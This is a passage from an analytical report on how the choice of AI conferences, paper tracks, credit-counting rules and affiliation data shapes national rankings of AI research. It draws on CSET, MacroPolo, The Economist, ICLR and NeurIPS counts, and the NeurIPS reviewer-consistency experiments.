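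Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, uses 13 conferences to track research by companies. It derived them from CSRankings, a website started by the computer scientist Emery Berger that ranks university departments by their professors' papers. CSRankings picks a few selective conferences in each field after consulting academics.

Two other bodies grade conferences across all of computer science. The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, sorts them into classes A, B and C. CORE, an association of university computing departments in Australia and New Zealand, uses the grades A*, A, B and C. Committees of academics assign the grades in both systems. CORE's committees also consider applications to change a grade, with evidence such as citations and the standing of the people who publish at the conference.

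| List | Top AI conferences | How it is made |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Research Centre, 2019 | AAAI, AIIDE, CVPR, ECML PKDD, IAAI, ICCV, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI, NeurIPS | Google Scholar's ranking and expert suggestions |
| CSET | AAAI, ACL, CVPR, ECCV, EMNLP, ICCV, ICML, IJCAI, KDD, NAACL, NeurIPS, SIGIR, WWW | Derived from CSRankings |
| CSRankings | Much the same as CSET's, plus ICLR | A few selective conferences per field, after consulting academics |
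| MacroPolo | NeurIPS | A single conference, for its balance of quantity and quality |
| CCF, class A in AI, 2022 | AAAI, ACL, CVPR, ICCV, ICML, IJCAI, NeurIPS | Committees of academics |
| CORE, grade A* | AAAI, ACL, CVPR, ICCV, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI, NeurIPS and others | Committees of academics, using data from applicants |

AAAI and IJCAI cover AI in general. CVPR, ICCV and ECCV cover computer vision, and ACL, EMNLP and NAACL cover natural language processing. KDD covers data mining, SIGIR covers search, and WWW covers the web.

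All the lists except MacroPolo's include AAAI, CVPR, ICCV, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS. The Centre's other choices are harder to explain. AIIDE is a conference on AI for computer games and other entertainment, and IAAI is about practical applications. But the Centre included no conference on language processing, the field that led to today's chatbots, even though De Prato and colleagues, in the same publication, treat it as one of the six main areas of AI.

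ACL and EMNLP may be missing from the list because Google Scholar files them under computational linguistics rather than AI. However, it also files CVPR and ICCV separately, under computer vision, and both made the list. The Centre or its experts apparently looked beyond the AI category for vision but not for language.

The Centre did not miss all language research, because some of it appears at general conferences, as the transformer and GPT-3 papers did at NeurIPS. But it would have missed the paper on BERT, a Google language model that changed how researchers process text. That paper won a best-paper award at NAACL in 2019.

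The other lists have gaps too. CSET's list leaves out ICLR, where researchers in 2015 presented the attention mechanism that the transformer builds on. CSRankings now includes ICLR, so CSET either dropped it or copied the list before CSRankings added it. MacroPolo counts only NeurIPS papers, so it misses ResNet, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical and one of the most influential results to come out of China. Four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing presented it at CVPR in 2016.

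Researchers also reuse conference lists from other projects. CSRankings was created to compare universities, and CSET used CSRankings' conferences to compare companies. Chen and colleagues used CSRankings data to measure the growth of AI publishing. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (Tan, Chen and Bu, 2026) used CSRankings data to identify institutions with strong AI research, keeping those that appeared in its AI-related fields in at least eight years between 2015 and 2025. If two such studies agree about who leads in AI, it may be partly because they started from the same conferences.

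### How the list shapes the result

Most analysts pool the papers from all their conferences and weight each paper equally, so a conference counts in proportion to the number of papers it accepts. According to CSET, AAAI accepted 1,594 papers in 2020, IJCAI 592 and KDD 338. A country's share of AAAI papers therefore mattered almost five times as much as its share of KDD papers, although KDD accepted a smaller fraction of its submissions.

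These weights change even when the list of conferences stays the same. ICML accepted 1,088 papers in 2020 and 6,552 in 2026, six times as many. A conference that did not grow over those years lost most of its influence on the total.

Adding or removing a large conference has a similar effect. The Joint Research Centre's list includes the three big machine learning conferences, while CSET's includes only two. The table shows how much each of the three would count within this group in 2026. The figures for ICML and ICLR are official, and the one for NeurIPS is Sokolov and Kogan's count of the main track.

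| Conference | Accepted papers, 2026 | Weight on the Centre's list | Weight on CSET's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 7,896 | 39.9% | 54.7% |
| ICML | 6,552 | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| ICLR | 5,355 | 27.0% | 0% |

Each conference's weight is its number of papers divided by the group's total, which is 19,803 with ICLR and 14,448 without it. The full lists contain other conferences, so the real weights would be lower, but NeurIPS would still count about 1.2 times as much as ICML on both lists.

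Suppose that one country produces 8% of the papers at ICLR and 4% at each of the other two conferences, while a second produces 3% at ICLR and 5% at each of the others. The first country leads by 5.1% to 4.5% when all three conferences are counted, but leaving out ICLR puts the second ahead by 5% to 4%, even though neither country's research has changed.

Real countries' scores probably vary less than this across these three conferences, because the conferences cover similar subjects. Sokolov and Kogan found that papers on AI agents made up between 3.4% and 4% of each in 2026. The differences should be larger between a conference on vision and one on language. De Prato and colleagues found that China was especially active in computer vision and connected vehicles, and the EU in robotics and AI applications. The United States had a much larger presence than the EU in language processing. Their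 profiles combine papers with patents and company descriptions, so they are only rough evidence of who publishes where. If papers follow the same pattern, leaving out ACL and EMNLP lowers the American score relative to Europe's, and counting only NeurIPS misses some of China's strength.

The Centre's list also includes ECML PKDD, a machine learning conference held in Europe. CCF puts it in class B, and CORE gives it an A, one grade below the top. European researchers can reach it more cheaply than American or Chinese researchers can, so it probably helped the EU's score, though only slightly, because it is much smaller than ICML or NeurIPS.

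Some conferences do not meet every year. ICCV takes place in odd years and ECCV in even years, so CSET used 2019 figures for ICCV in a table for 2020. CSET lists both conferences and therefore has one of them every year, while the Joint Research Centre lists only ICCV. CSET's table gives totals for five of the Centre's conferences: AAAI, IJCAI, ICML, CVPR and ICCV. If they all stayed the same size, CVPR and ICCV together would contribute 44% of the papers in odd years, and CVPR alone would contribute 31% in even years. A country that specialised in vision would seem to decline and recover every two years. AI Watch avoided these swings by adding up many years, but leaving out ECCV still gave vision less weight in its total.

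An analyst can stop large conferences from dominating by averaging a country's share of each conference, but this gives small conferences too much weight. A single paper at a conference with 40 papers would count as much as 197 papers at NeurIPS, and a small conference on games would count as much as the largest machine learning conference.

CSRankings compromises by combining fields instead of individual conferences. A simplified version of its formula with two fields adds one to a university's number of papers in each, multiplies the results and takes the square root. A university with nine papers on machine learning and none on language scores √(10 × 1), or about 3.2. One with four papers in each scores √(5 × 5), or 5, despite having one paper fewer in total. This stops a big field from outweighing a small one, but it also rewards breadth, and a country can be at the frontier of one field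 without being strong in them all.

### What happens inside one conference

A conference's paper count also depends on which tracks are included. For 2026, NeurIPS issued separate calls for main-track papers, evaluations and datasets, position papers, reproducibility studies, competitions, workshops, creative AI and journal papers, according to its conference page.

The evaluations and datasets track is the easiest to include by accident. Its papers describe collections of data for training AI systems, or ways of testing them. NeurIPS (2026) publishes these papers in the same proceedings as the main track, and authors use the same template. Anyone who counts the files in the proceedings will include both tracks.

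The track also changed its name this year from Datasets and Benchmarks, and NeurIPS (2026) widened its scope to cover evaluation as a scientific subject. A program that searched for the old name would find none of the track's 2026 papers. The wider scope may also have drawn evaluation papers away from the main track, which would reduce the main-track count of a country that is good at testing AI systems.

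Conferences differ in whether their main track includes benchmark papers. When Sokolov and Kogan removed benchmark papers from their data, ICLR fell from 5,355 papers to 4,915, but the NeurIPS main track stayed at 7,896. A main-track count therefore includes several hundred benchmark papers from ICLR but leaves out similar work from NeurIPS. ICML lost only 11 papers, probably more because of how it labels papers than because of what it publishes.

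Position papers argue for a view about the field instead of reporting a new method or result. NeurIPS received 969 of them in 2026 and rejected 178 without full review after checking for AI-generated text. The position paper track accepted only 40 papers in 2025, so counting it hardly changes a country's total.

Of the 88 papers in NeurIPS's journal track, 64 came from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. An analyst who counts both journals and conferences would count these papers twice. The reproducibility track, in which researchers check earlier results, added another 16 papers, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026).

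Workshops are a much larger addition. NeurIPS (2026) chose 102 of them from 454 valid proposals, partly according to how many rooms each site had. It reviews the workshop proposals, but each workshop solicits and selects its own papers, so standards can vary widely. Many workshops also let authors publish the same work at a full conference, so a paper could be counted again a year later.

Workshop papers are still useful for spotting new topics, though less so for ranking countries. NeurIPS suggested 29 August as their submission date, nearly four months after the main-track deadline, so they give an earlier view of what researchers are working on. This matters because results in the field quickly become outdated.

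The next table shows how the total for NeurIPS 2026 grows with each added group. The last two rows are rough estimates. The estimate for evaluations and datasets assumes that the track is the same size relative to the main track as its predecessor was in 2025, when it received 1,995 submissions and probably accepted about a quarter. The workshop estimate assumes an average of 50 papers per workshop.

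| Papers included | Total | Increase over the main track |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | 7,896 | None |
| Plus journal track | 7,984 | 1.1% |
| Plus reproducibility track | 8,000 | 1.3% |
| Plus evaluations and datasets | About 8,750 | 11% |
| Plus workshops | About 13,850 | 75% |

Counting more tracks raises the total but does not necessarily change the ranking. A country that wrote 5% of the papers in every track would have a 5% share whichever tracks the analyst included. The choice matters when countries or organisations favour different tracks, or when someone compares figures that cover different tracks. For example, Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) gives its "over 130 accepted papers" separately from 6 position papers and 4 journal papers, whereas MCML's headline figure for NeurIPS combined the main track with workshops.

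Even official totals can be unclear. ICML's official total for 2026 is 200 higher than the 6,352 main-track papers Sokolov and Kogan counted. It may include position papers, which would explain at least part of the difference.

CSET counted 1,155 ICML publications by companies in 2020, but its own table lists only 1,088 accepted ICML papers that year, including those with no company authors. CSET may have counted a paper once for every company that worked on it, or its database may have filed workshop papers under ICML. CSET also found that companies published less at CVPR than at most of the other conferences, although CVPR accepted more papers than ICML in 2020. CSET links this to CVPR's narrower subject, but incomplete CVPR records would produce the same result. Two analysts who count the same conferences could therefore get different totals because their databases assign different papers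 to each conference.

### What a defensible list needs

A good list follows a rule that someone else could apply. The rule names the fields that count as AI, sets a minimum level of citations or selectivity within each, and specifies which tracks to include. "Top AI conferences" is too vague to justify including AIIDE but leaving out ACL. Experts can still overrule the rule, as long as the analyst says where they did and why. Fixing the rule before calculating national totals also helps prevent people from choosing conferences that favor their own country.

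The list also needs a date. De Prato and colleagues applied a list published in 2019 to papers going back to 2009, when ICLR did not yet exist. This judges earlier years by 2019 standards, so a conference that was important in 2009 but had faded by 2019 would not appear. The Centre may also have changed its list later. Its 2021 index refers to top AI and robotics conferences, but none of the ten in the 2019 annex is a dedicated robotics conference.

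Regular revision allows a list to include new conferences. CCF's 2022 edition still omitted ICLR a decade after its founding, although it had become one of the three main machine learning conferences. But each revision also makes it harder to compare years, because a country's results can improve when a conference where it publishes heavily joins the list. Analysts can measure the effect of a revision by calculating at least one year's results with both the old and new lists. Revisions also matter to researchers, since some employers reward them for publishing at listed venues.

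The analyst should recalculate the ranking with other reasonable lists, first removing each conference in turn, then adding the strongest omitted candidates, such as ACL and EMNLP for the Centre's list. If a country stays second throughout, its rank does not depend on the choice of conferences, but if it moves between second and fourth, the analyst should report that range. America's two-to-one lead over the EU in AI Watch's 2021 index would probably survive most changes to the list. The EU's lead over China is more worth testing, because the two specialise in different parts of AI.

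## How do accepted papers become national rankings, and what do they show?

After choosing the conferences, an analyst must decide which country or organisation gets the credit for each paper. This is easy when all the authors work at one university, but many papers have authors from several institutions or countries. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2026) recorded 12,957 affiliations on 5,352 ICLR 2026 papers, or about 2.4 per paper. The rule for dividing the credit can change which country ranks first.

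### Six ways to score one paper

Suppose a paper has four authors. The first author works at Google's London office, and the other three work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. All four earned their undergraduate degrees in China.

| Rule | China | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole count | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fractional count by author | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fractional count by organisation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
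| First-author count | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Company headquarters, fractional by author | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Country of first degree, fractional by author | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under a whole count, China and the UK each get a full point, so one paper adds two points to the world total. A fractional count by author gives China three quarters of a point and the UK one quarter. Splitting the point by organisation, as the Joint Research Centre did for R2, gives each country half, because Tsinghua and Google are one organisation each. A first-author count gives the whole point to the UK. If the analyst assigns Google's researcher to the company's headquarters in California, the UK gets nothing, and its quarter point in the fractional count by author goes to the United States.

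Specialists in measuring research have argued about these rules for decades. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) recommends fractional counts for comparing countries, because whole counts include a joint paper several times and so favour fields where joint papers are common. Waltman and van Eck generally prefer to split credit by author, because an organisation with nine of a paper's ten authors probably did more than half the work, yet the Joint Research Centre's rule would give it only half the credit. They admit that nobody can be sure without knowing who did what, and the tenth author may have had the idea or supplied the computing power.

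*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) found no general agreement on whether whole or fractional counts are better, and suggested that they measure different things. A whole count shows how many papers a country contributed to, while a fractional count is closer to how much of the research it did. These are the two best-known methods, and *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) describes many others.

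First-author counts are popular in machine learning because the first author has usually done most of the work. But they leave out everyone else, including the senior researcher who often runs the project, and make little sense for papers that list authors alphabetically. Some publishers instead use the corresponding author, who handles questions about the paper. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that, by corresponding author, China accounted for 40% of the 40,000 articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, twice its share in 2020.

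A company's paper can be counted under the country of the office that produced it or the country of the company's headquarters. AI Watch faced the same choice with Intel's work in Belgium. The choice can completely reverse the result. The ResNet paper, from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, counts as wholly Chinese by office location but wholly American by headquarters.

The country of someone's first degree is a rough guide to where they come from. It misclassifies people who went abroad at 18, so a student who left Shanghai for an American college counts as American. Think tanks also tend to describe people who took a first degree in China as "Chinese-origin", and the press tends to call them "Chinese-born", although nobody checked where they were born.

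### MacroPolo's sample

Papers don't show where their authors studied, so MacroPolo's staff had to look people up on LinkedIn and personal websites. Doing this for every author would have been too much work, so they drew a random sample of papers and looked up everyone listed on them. The 2019 sample had 175 papers with 675 authors, and the 2022 sample had 186 papers with 867 authors.

It gave a margin of error of 7% at a confidence level of 95%. If MacroPolo had repeated the draw many times, an estimate such as the share of authors educated in China would have landed within seven percentage points of the true figure about 19 times out of 20. The usual formula for a share near 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest, is:

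1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of independent observations. With 186 papers, the margin is 7.2%. Because the sample covered about one in 14 of the accepted papers, it is slightly more accurate than a sample of the same size from an unlimited population. The standard correction multiplies the margin by √((2,671 − 186) ÷ 2,670), or 0.965, reducing it to 6.9%. The 175 papers from 2019 also give 6.9% after the correction. If MacroPolo had used its 867 authors as *n*, the margin would have been about 3.3%.

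Papers were the safer choice because co-authors often work in the same laboratory, so their locations are not independent. If every paper came from a single country, MacroPolo would have gained nothing by looking up the other four authors after the first, and would have had only 186 independent pieces of information, however many names it collected.

Real papers fall in between. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of authors per paper and *ρ* measures how alike co-authors are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. In 2022 *m* was about 4.7. If *ρ* were 0.5, the 867 authors would count as about 306 independent people, and the margin would be between 5% and 6%. MacroPolo's 7% therefore looks slightly cautious, though a few papers with very long author lists could widen the margin enough to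 close the gap. A single paper with 40 authors at one company would supply almost 5% of the people in the sample.

The margin of error is much wider for small groups. MacroPolo reported that a fifth of India-educated researchers worked in India in 2022, whereas nearly all had gone abroad in 2019. Its 2019 percentages imply that only about 44 people in the sample had studied in India and worked in the United States. Even if those 44 were independent of one another, an estimate about them could be wrong by 15 percentage points. The reported change for India may well be right, but it probably depends on a few people.

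MacroPolo's methodology page also gives two totals for accepted papers in 2022, 2,761 and 2,671. The second must be right, because it is 25.7% of the 10,411 submissions, which matches the acceptance rate on the same page, while 2,761 would be 26.5%. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), which tracks several AI conferences, counts 2,674. Someone at MacroPolo probably swapped two digits, and the mistake hardly affects the margin.

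Official figures can be confusing. NeurIPS (2022) reported 2,905 accepted papers from 9,634 full submissions and gave the acceptance rate as 20%, but those figures work out to 30%. The accepted total probably includes papers from other tracks.

MacroPolo traced all 955 researchers whose papers were selected for talks in 2022, so its figures for this group have no sampling error. It called them the "most elite", roughly the top 2%. In 2019, however, only 0.5% of submissions became talks, so comparing the two years' elites means comparing the 2022 group with one that was almost four times harder to join.

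### From 2019 to 2025

America's lead in the 2019 MacroPolo sample depended heavily on researchers who had come from other countries. Matt Sheehan, who worked on the original study, and Sophie Zhuang summarise the results in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). In the sample, 59% of researchers worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones, but 29% had taken their first degree in China, compared with 20% in the United States.

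By 2022 China was keeping many more of its graduates. In *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), MacroPolo found that the share of authors educated in China had reached 47%. OODA Loop reported that the American share was about 18%. China's share of the workforce more than doubled to 28%, while the American share fell to 42%. MacroPolo also found that researchers everywhere had become less mobile. 42% worked outside their home country, down 13 percentage points in three years.

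MacroPolo closed before it could repeat the study, so The Economist did, for *China is winning the AI talent race*, published in March 2026. The magazine took a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025, with almost 4,000 authors, and traced the authors using AI and manual searches. Half had taken their first degree in China and 12% in the United States. Nine of the ten universities that had educated the most authors were Chinese. Tsinghua alone had educated 4%, compared with 1% for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

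| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | About 50% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| China-educated authors who worked in China | 37% | 58% | 68% |

Most of China's rise comes from educating a larger share of authors and keeping more of those it educated (the first and last rows). Multiplying the two rows gives the share of all authors who both studied and worked in China, which was about 11% in 2019 and 34% in 2025. If China had educated half of the authors in 2025 but kept only 37% of them, as in 2019, the share would have been 18%. If it had kept 68% but educated only 29% of the authors, as in 2019, the share would have been 20%. China needed both changes to overtake the United States.

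The share educated in China grew by 18 percentage points between 2019 and 2022. That is too much to be an accident of sampling, because the margin of error for a difference between two samples of this size is about 10 points. The five-point gap between the two countries' workforces in 2025 is less certain. If it comes from the sample of 600 papers, its margin of error is about six points, so the sample alone could not establish which country was ahead.

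The Economist also counted what appears to be every paper by its first author's country, and that count has no sampling error. It found 2,152 papers with a first author in China and 1,810 with one in the United States. This was the first year in which China led. South Korea came third with 244, followed by Britain with 230 and Germany with 210. The 27 EU members had 550 between them, less than 10% of the total. AI Watch had put the EU ahead of China for 2009–2020, but that ranking is now badly outdated as a guide for governments.

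The Economist's national figures add up to 5,763, which is 473 more than the number of papers in the main track. The datasets and benchmarks track, with roughly 500 papers, probably explains the difference. Including it should not change the order at the top. China leads the United States by 342 papers, and the extra track could account for that whole lead only if almost three-quarters of its papers came from China and none came from the United States.

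The Economist suggested that if the trend of the past decade continued, researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one by 2028. Extending the changes from 2022 to 2025 for another three years gives roughly that ratio, with about 46% for China and 22% for the United States. But China's share grew by 17 percentage points between the first and second studies and by only nine between the second and third. If growth slows again, the ratio will be lower. The Economist also noted that China gives academics stronger incentives to publish at conferences and that many of America's best researchers work in secretive labs.

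Damien Ma and Binyi Yang concluded in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) that the United States and China were both extending their lead in top AI talent, and that the rest of Asia was rising while Europe was slipping.

A page titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker* and labeled version 3.0, on an archive of MacroPolo's website, gives a different figure for NeurIPS 2024, with 38% of authors educated in China. That would mean the share fell nine points from 2022 to 2024, then rose 12 points by 2025. But MacroPolo announced in its closing notice on the same site that it would publish no new work there. The 38% figure needs another source before anyone relies on it.

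### Papers by both countries

Researchers in the United States and China also write papers together. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, from January 2026, found that 141 of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, or about 3%, had authors from institutions in both countries.

International collaborations affect the ranking less than one might expect. A paper by one American and one Chinese university adds a full point to each country under a whole count and half a point to each under a fractional count by organisation, so the gap between them stays the same either way. The choice of counting rule matters more when one country supplies more of the authors or institutions, or when other countries are involved.

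WIRED's total also depends on what counts as a joint paper. A paper by researchers at Tsinghua and Microsoft's Beijing laboratory is domestic if institutions are classified by location, but Sino-American if they are classified by headquarters. A figure for one year also cannot show whether the two countries are collaborating more. Marina Zhang, a researcher who spoke to The Wire China, sees the share of joint papers in AI and related research declining.

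### Two winners at ICLR 2026

In spring 2026, a chart of ICLR papers spread widely on social media. Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist at Seattle Children's Hospital, had collected the authors' institutions from more than 5,000 accepted papers. Ling reported in *Basically a Chinese racket* that mainland China had about 44% of the total and the United States about 32%. Tsinghua had 332 papers, roughly twice as many as Stanford.

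Those percentages are shares of the combined credit of the 50 institutions with the most papers, not shares of the papers at the conference. Lopushanskyy gave each institution a full point for every paper on which it appeared, so a paper by three universities in Beijing added three times as much to China's total as a paper by one American university added to America's.

Lopushanskyy also published a fractional count that split credit for each paper among its institutions. The South China Morning Post reported that the United States had 28.3% in that count and mainland China had 28.1%. At a conference of this size, the difference is about 11 papers.

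Sharing the credit, which is how the newspaper explained the change, is probably part of it, but the comparison also seems to move from the top 50 institutions to all of them. In the first version, China, the United States and Hong Kong together had about 84% of the total. In the second, China and the United States had 56%, leaving a much larger share for other countries and for institutions that Lopushanskyy could not place in any country. China may have lost more because its output is concentrated in a few very large universities, or because its papers list more institutions. Separating these effects would require recalculating either the whole count for all institutions or the fractional count for the top 50.

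National rankings also depend on whether Hong Kong is counted as part of China. Lopushanskyy listed it separately, with 7.7% of the credit among the top 50 institutions. Adding that to the mainland's 44% would give China more than half. MacroPolo counted Hong Kong as part of China, and The Economist apparently did too, since Hong Kong does not appear on its list of countries.

Other counts of the same conference produced different results. In *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026*, SuanNi credited Chinese institutions with 5,000 papers and American ones with 3,785, which together far exceed the number of papers accepted. SuanNi also put China's share of the posters at roughly 40%, or about 2,050 papers, so the 5,000 must count many papers several times. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* counted every author of every paper and found 11,395 in China and 5,251 in the United States, but did not specify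 whether this included rejected submissions. The table adds the first-author count for NeurIPS 2025 and the figures from Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*.

| Conference and source | What gets a point | China | US | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, The Economist | Each first author | 2,152 | 1,810 | 1.19 |
| NeurIPS 2025, Paper Copilot | Each author | 12,046 | 9,058 | 1.33 |
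| ICLR 2026, Lopushanskyy, top 50 | Each institution on a paper | 44% | 32% | 1.38 |
| ICLR 2026, Lopushanskyy, fractional | Each paper, split by institution | 28.1% | 28.3% | 0.99 |
| ICLR 2026, SuanNi | Probably each institution on a paper | 5,000 | 3,785 | 1.32 |
| ICLR 2026, Paper Copilot | Each author | 11,395 | 5,251 | 2.17 |

For ICLR alone, the results range from a tie to a Chinese lead of more than two to one. Counting every author gives more weight to papers with long author lists, which seems to help China. NeurIPS had about 5.6 authors per first author in China, compared with 5.0 in the United States. The two figures come from different datasets, so the comparison is rough.

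MacroPolo and The Economist also calculated national shares by counting people rather than papers, which makes their results sensitive to team size. The average paper in their samples had 3.9 authors in 2019, 4.7 in 2022 and more than six in 2025. If teams in China grew faster than teams elsewhere, part of China's rise in those studies reflects longer author lists. China still leads in the first-author count, which avoids this problem.

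Rankings of single institutions vary too. AI World, a project affiliated with a European think tank, analysed all the accepted papers at NeurIPS 2025. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team counted each separate affiliation on a paper, even when one author had both a university and a company. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* lists the resulting order as Tsinghua first, Google second and Peking University third. In Paper Copilot's count of authors, Peking University is second and Google third. MacroPolo would have assigned a professor who also worked at Google to whichever institution supplied the email address on the paper.

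Some results hold under several counting rules. Tsinghua came first at ICLR whether Lopushanskyy counted all its papers or only the 174 with a first author there, and it leads both of Paper Copilot's lists. China led at NeurIPS 2025 by first author and by total authors, and *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025*, an AI World analysis (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025), also found it to be the largest contributor. China's lead at ICLR 2026 is less certain, because it disappears in the one count that gives every paper the same weight.

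### The researchers who stayed in America

A new sample every three years shows how the mix of authors changes, but not what happened to researchers in earlier samples. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had studied in China and were then working in the United States. In 2025, 87 still worked at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

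Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral jobs. Of the ten who moved to China, two founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, whose company, Moonshot AI, makes the Kimi models.

This result seems to conflict with The Economist's finding that more Chinese researchers are going home. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12% of those in the 2019 sample had returned, compared with 28% in 2025. But Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already in America in 2019, whereas The Economist's 2025 sample includes many who graduated later and some who had studied in other countries. It also includes only people who still publish at NeurIPS. Sheehan and Zhuang would count someone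 who left a university for a company that publishes little as having stayed in America, but that person would probably be absent from The Economist's sample.

The group is also small. If its 100 people are treated as a random sample, the result is compatible with a true share of 79% to 92%. Sheehan and Zhuang think the bigger change is in who comes to America. The United States kept most of the researchers it had, while a growing share of Chinese graduates never left China.

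### Errors in the data

All these counts depend on knowing where the authors work, and analysts increasingly often don't know. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues marked affiliations they could not place in any country as unknown and left them out of their shares. Unknown affiliations accounted for less than 1% of NeurIPS papers in 2019, 10% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. At ICLR 2026 they accounted for 12%.

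If the country is unknown for a fifth of papers, those papers could change which country ranks first, but only if their mix of countries were quite different from the rest. Suppose that China leads by 37% to 32% among the 80% of papers with a known country. The two countries would tie overall only if America's share of the unknown papers were 20 percentage points higher than China's. A lead as narrow as the American one in Lopushanskyy's fractional count could disappear much more easily.

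Datasets of accepted papers can also include rejected ones. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues set out to collect accepted papers, but they list 2,619 for ICLR in 2022 and 3,804 in 2023, while *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* counts 1,094 and 1,576. The larger counts probably include rejected submissions. Paper Copilot's data for NeurIPS 2025 also contain 251 rejected papers.

Many papers do not print a country. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) used a language model to read the first page of more than 73,000 papers on language processing, and found a country next to only 38.5% of the affiliations. A public register of research organisations supplied most of the rest. Using the register works well for a university with one campus, but is less reliable for Northeastern University, a name shared by one institution in the United States and another in China, or for a paper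 that gives an author's employer as "Google" without a city.

Analysts can take affiliations from the papers themselves or from a commercial database. Lopushanskyy downloaded the PDFs, so no paper was missing, but some authors had written only "Department of Computer Science" and were categorized as "Other". *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025* (Sallan, 2026) used Scopus, a large database of publications, because its addresses are more consistent. Of 976 different affiliations, 938 came with a country, and an AI tool identified the country for the other 38.

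Sallan's count put the United States first and China second, but it covered only 504 of the 3,704 papers ICLR accepted that year. Nothing suggests that those 504 were a random sample, so the ranking may reflect which papers Scopus had processed more than it reflects the conference. Lopushanskyy had addresses for all the papers, though they were imperfect. For a national ranking, that is usually better than having nearly perfect addresses for a seventh of the papers, as Sallan did, because an analyst can at least report how many addresses are missing.

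Commercial databases also have gaps. According to *Red alert* (2025), Scopus contains millions of publications that list an affiliation but no country, compared with 11 in the Web of Science core collection. Often the address lacks a country, but sometimes the software fails to recognize the one given. More than 9,200 records contain the misspelling "United Kingdon", and Scopus had left about 6,400 of those without a country. Conference papers may be especially likely to lack affiliation data. *The prevalence and impact of university affiliation discrepancies* (2021) examined Qatar University papers that another database, Dimensions, had failed to link to the university. Most were conference papers or book chapters for which Dimensions had recorded no affiliations.

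## Does acceptance pick out the best research?

Even with a correct address for every author, a count of accepted papers shows who does the best research only if reviewers accept the best papers. MacroPolo assumed that they do, and extended the assumption from papers to people. Because NeurIPS accepted about 25% of submissions, MacroPolo's 2023 talent tracker described the conference's authors as "a good proxy for the top-tier (top ~20%)" of AI researchers.

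### From a share of papers to a share of people

An acceptance rate is the share of submitted papers that a conference accepts. It can't be used as the share of researchers whose work was accepted, because NeurIPS authors submit different numbers of papers, usually in teams, and many AI researchers submit nothing.

Suppose every paper has a 25% chance of acceptance. Someone who submits one paper has a 25% chance of joining MacroPolo's top tier, while someone who submits four has a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) if the decisions are independent. Writing more papers of the same quality therefore improves someone's chance of being counted as "top-tier". Every co-author of an accepted paper also counts, so a student who ran a few experiments for a paper with 20 authors joins the tier along with the person who had the idea.

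MacroPolo also doesn't give the size of the field its top 20% comes from. The 2022 conference's accepted papers had about 4.7 authors each, or roughly 12,450 names in total. If those were all different people, they could be the top fifth of a field of about 62,000. The field may be much larger, and many good researchers in robotics or language processing prefer other conferences.

NeurIPS authors could still be better on average than people whose papers the conference rejected. That is a weaker claim than MacroPolo's, and it depends on how well reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones.

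### When two committees judge the same papers

NeurIPS has tested its reviewers twice by having two committees judge the same papers. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first test as programme chairs in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers into two groups, which judged these papers separately (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

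The 2021 chairs repeated the test with five times as many papers. They copied each chosen paper, assigned it twice the usual number of reviewers, and divided the reviewers at random between the two copies (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). The reviewers did not know that a second copy existed.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
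| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

The committees disagreed about only a quarter of the papers because both rejected most of them. But of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. If both committees had chosen at random in 2021, that share would have been 77%, so the reviewers did better than chance but were still far from consistent. The 2014 result is less precise because each committee accepted fewer than 50 papers.

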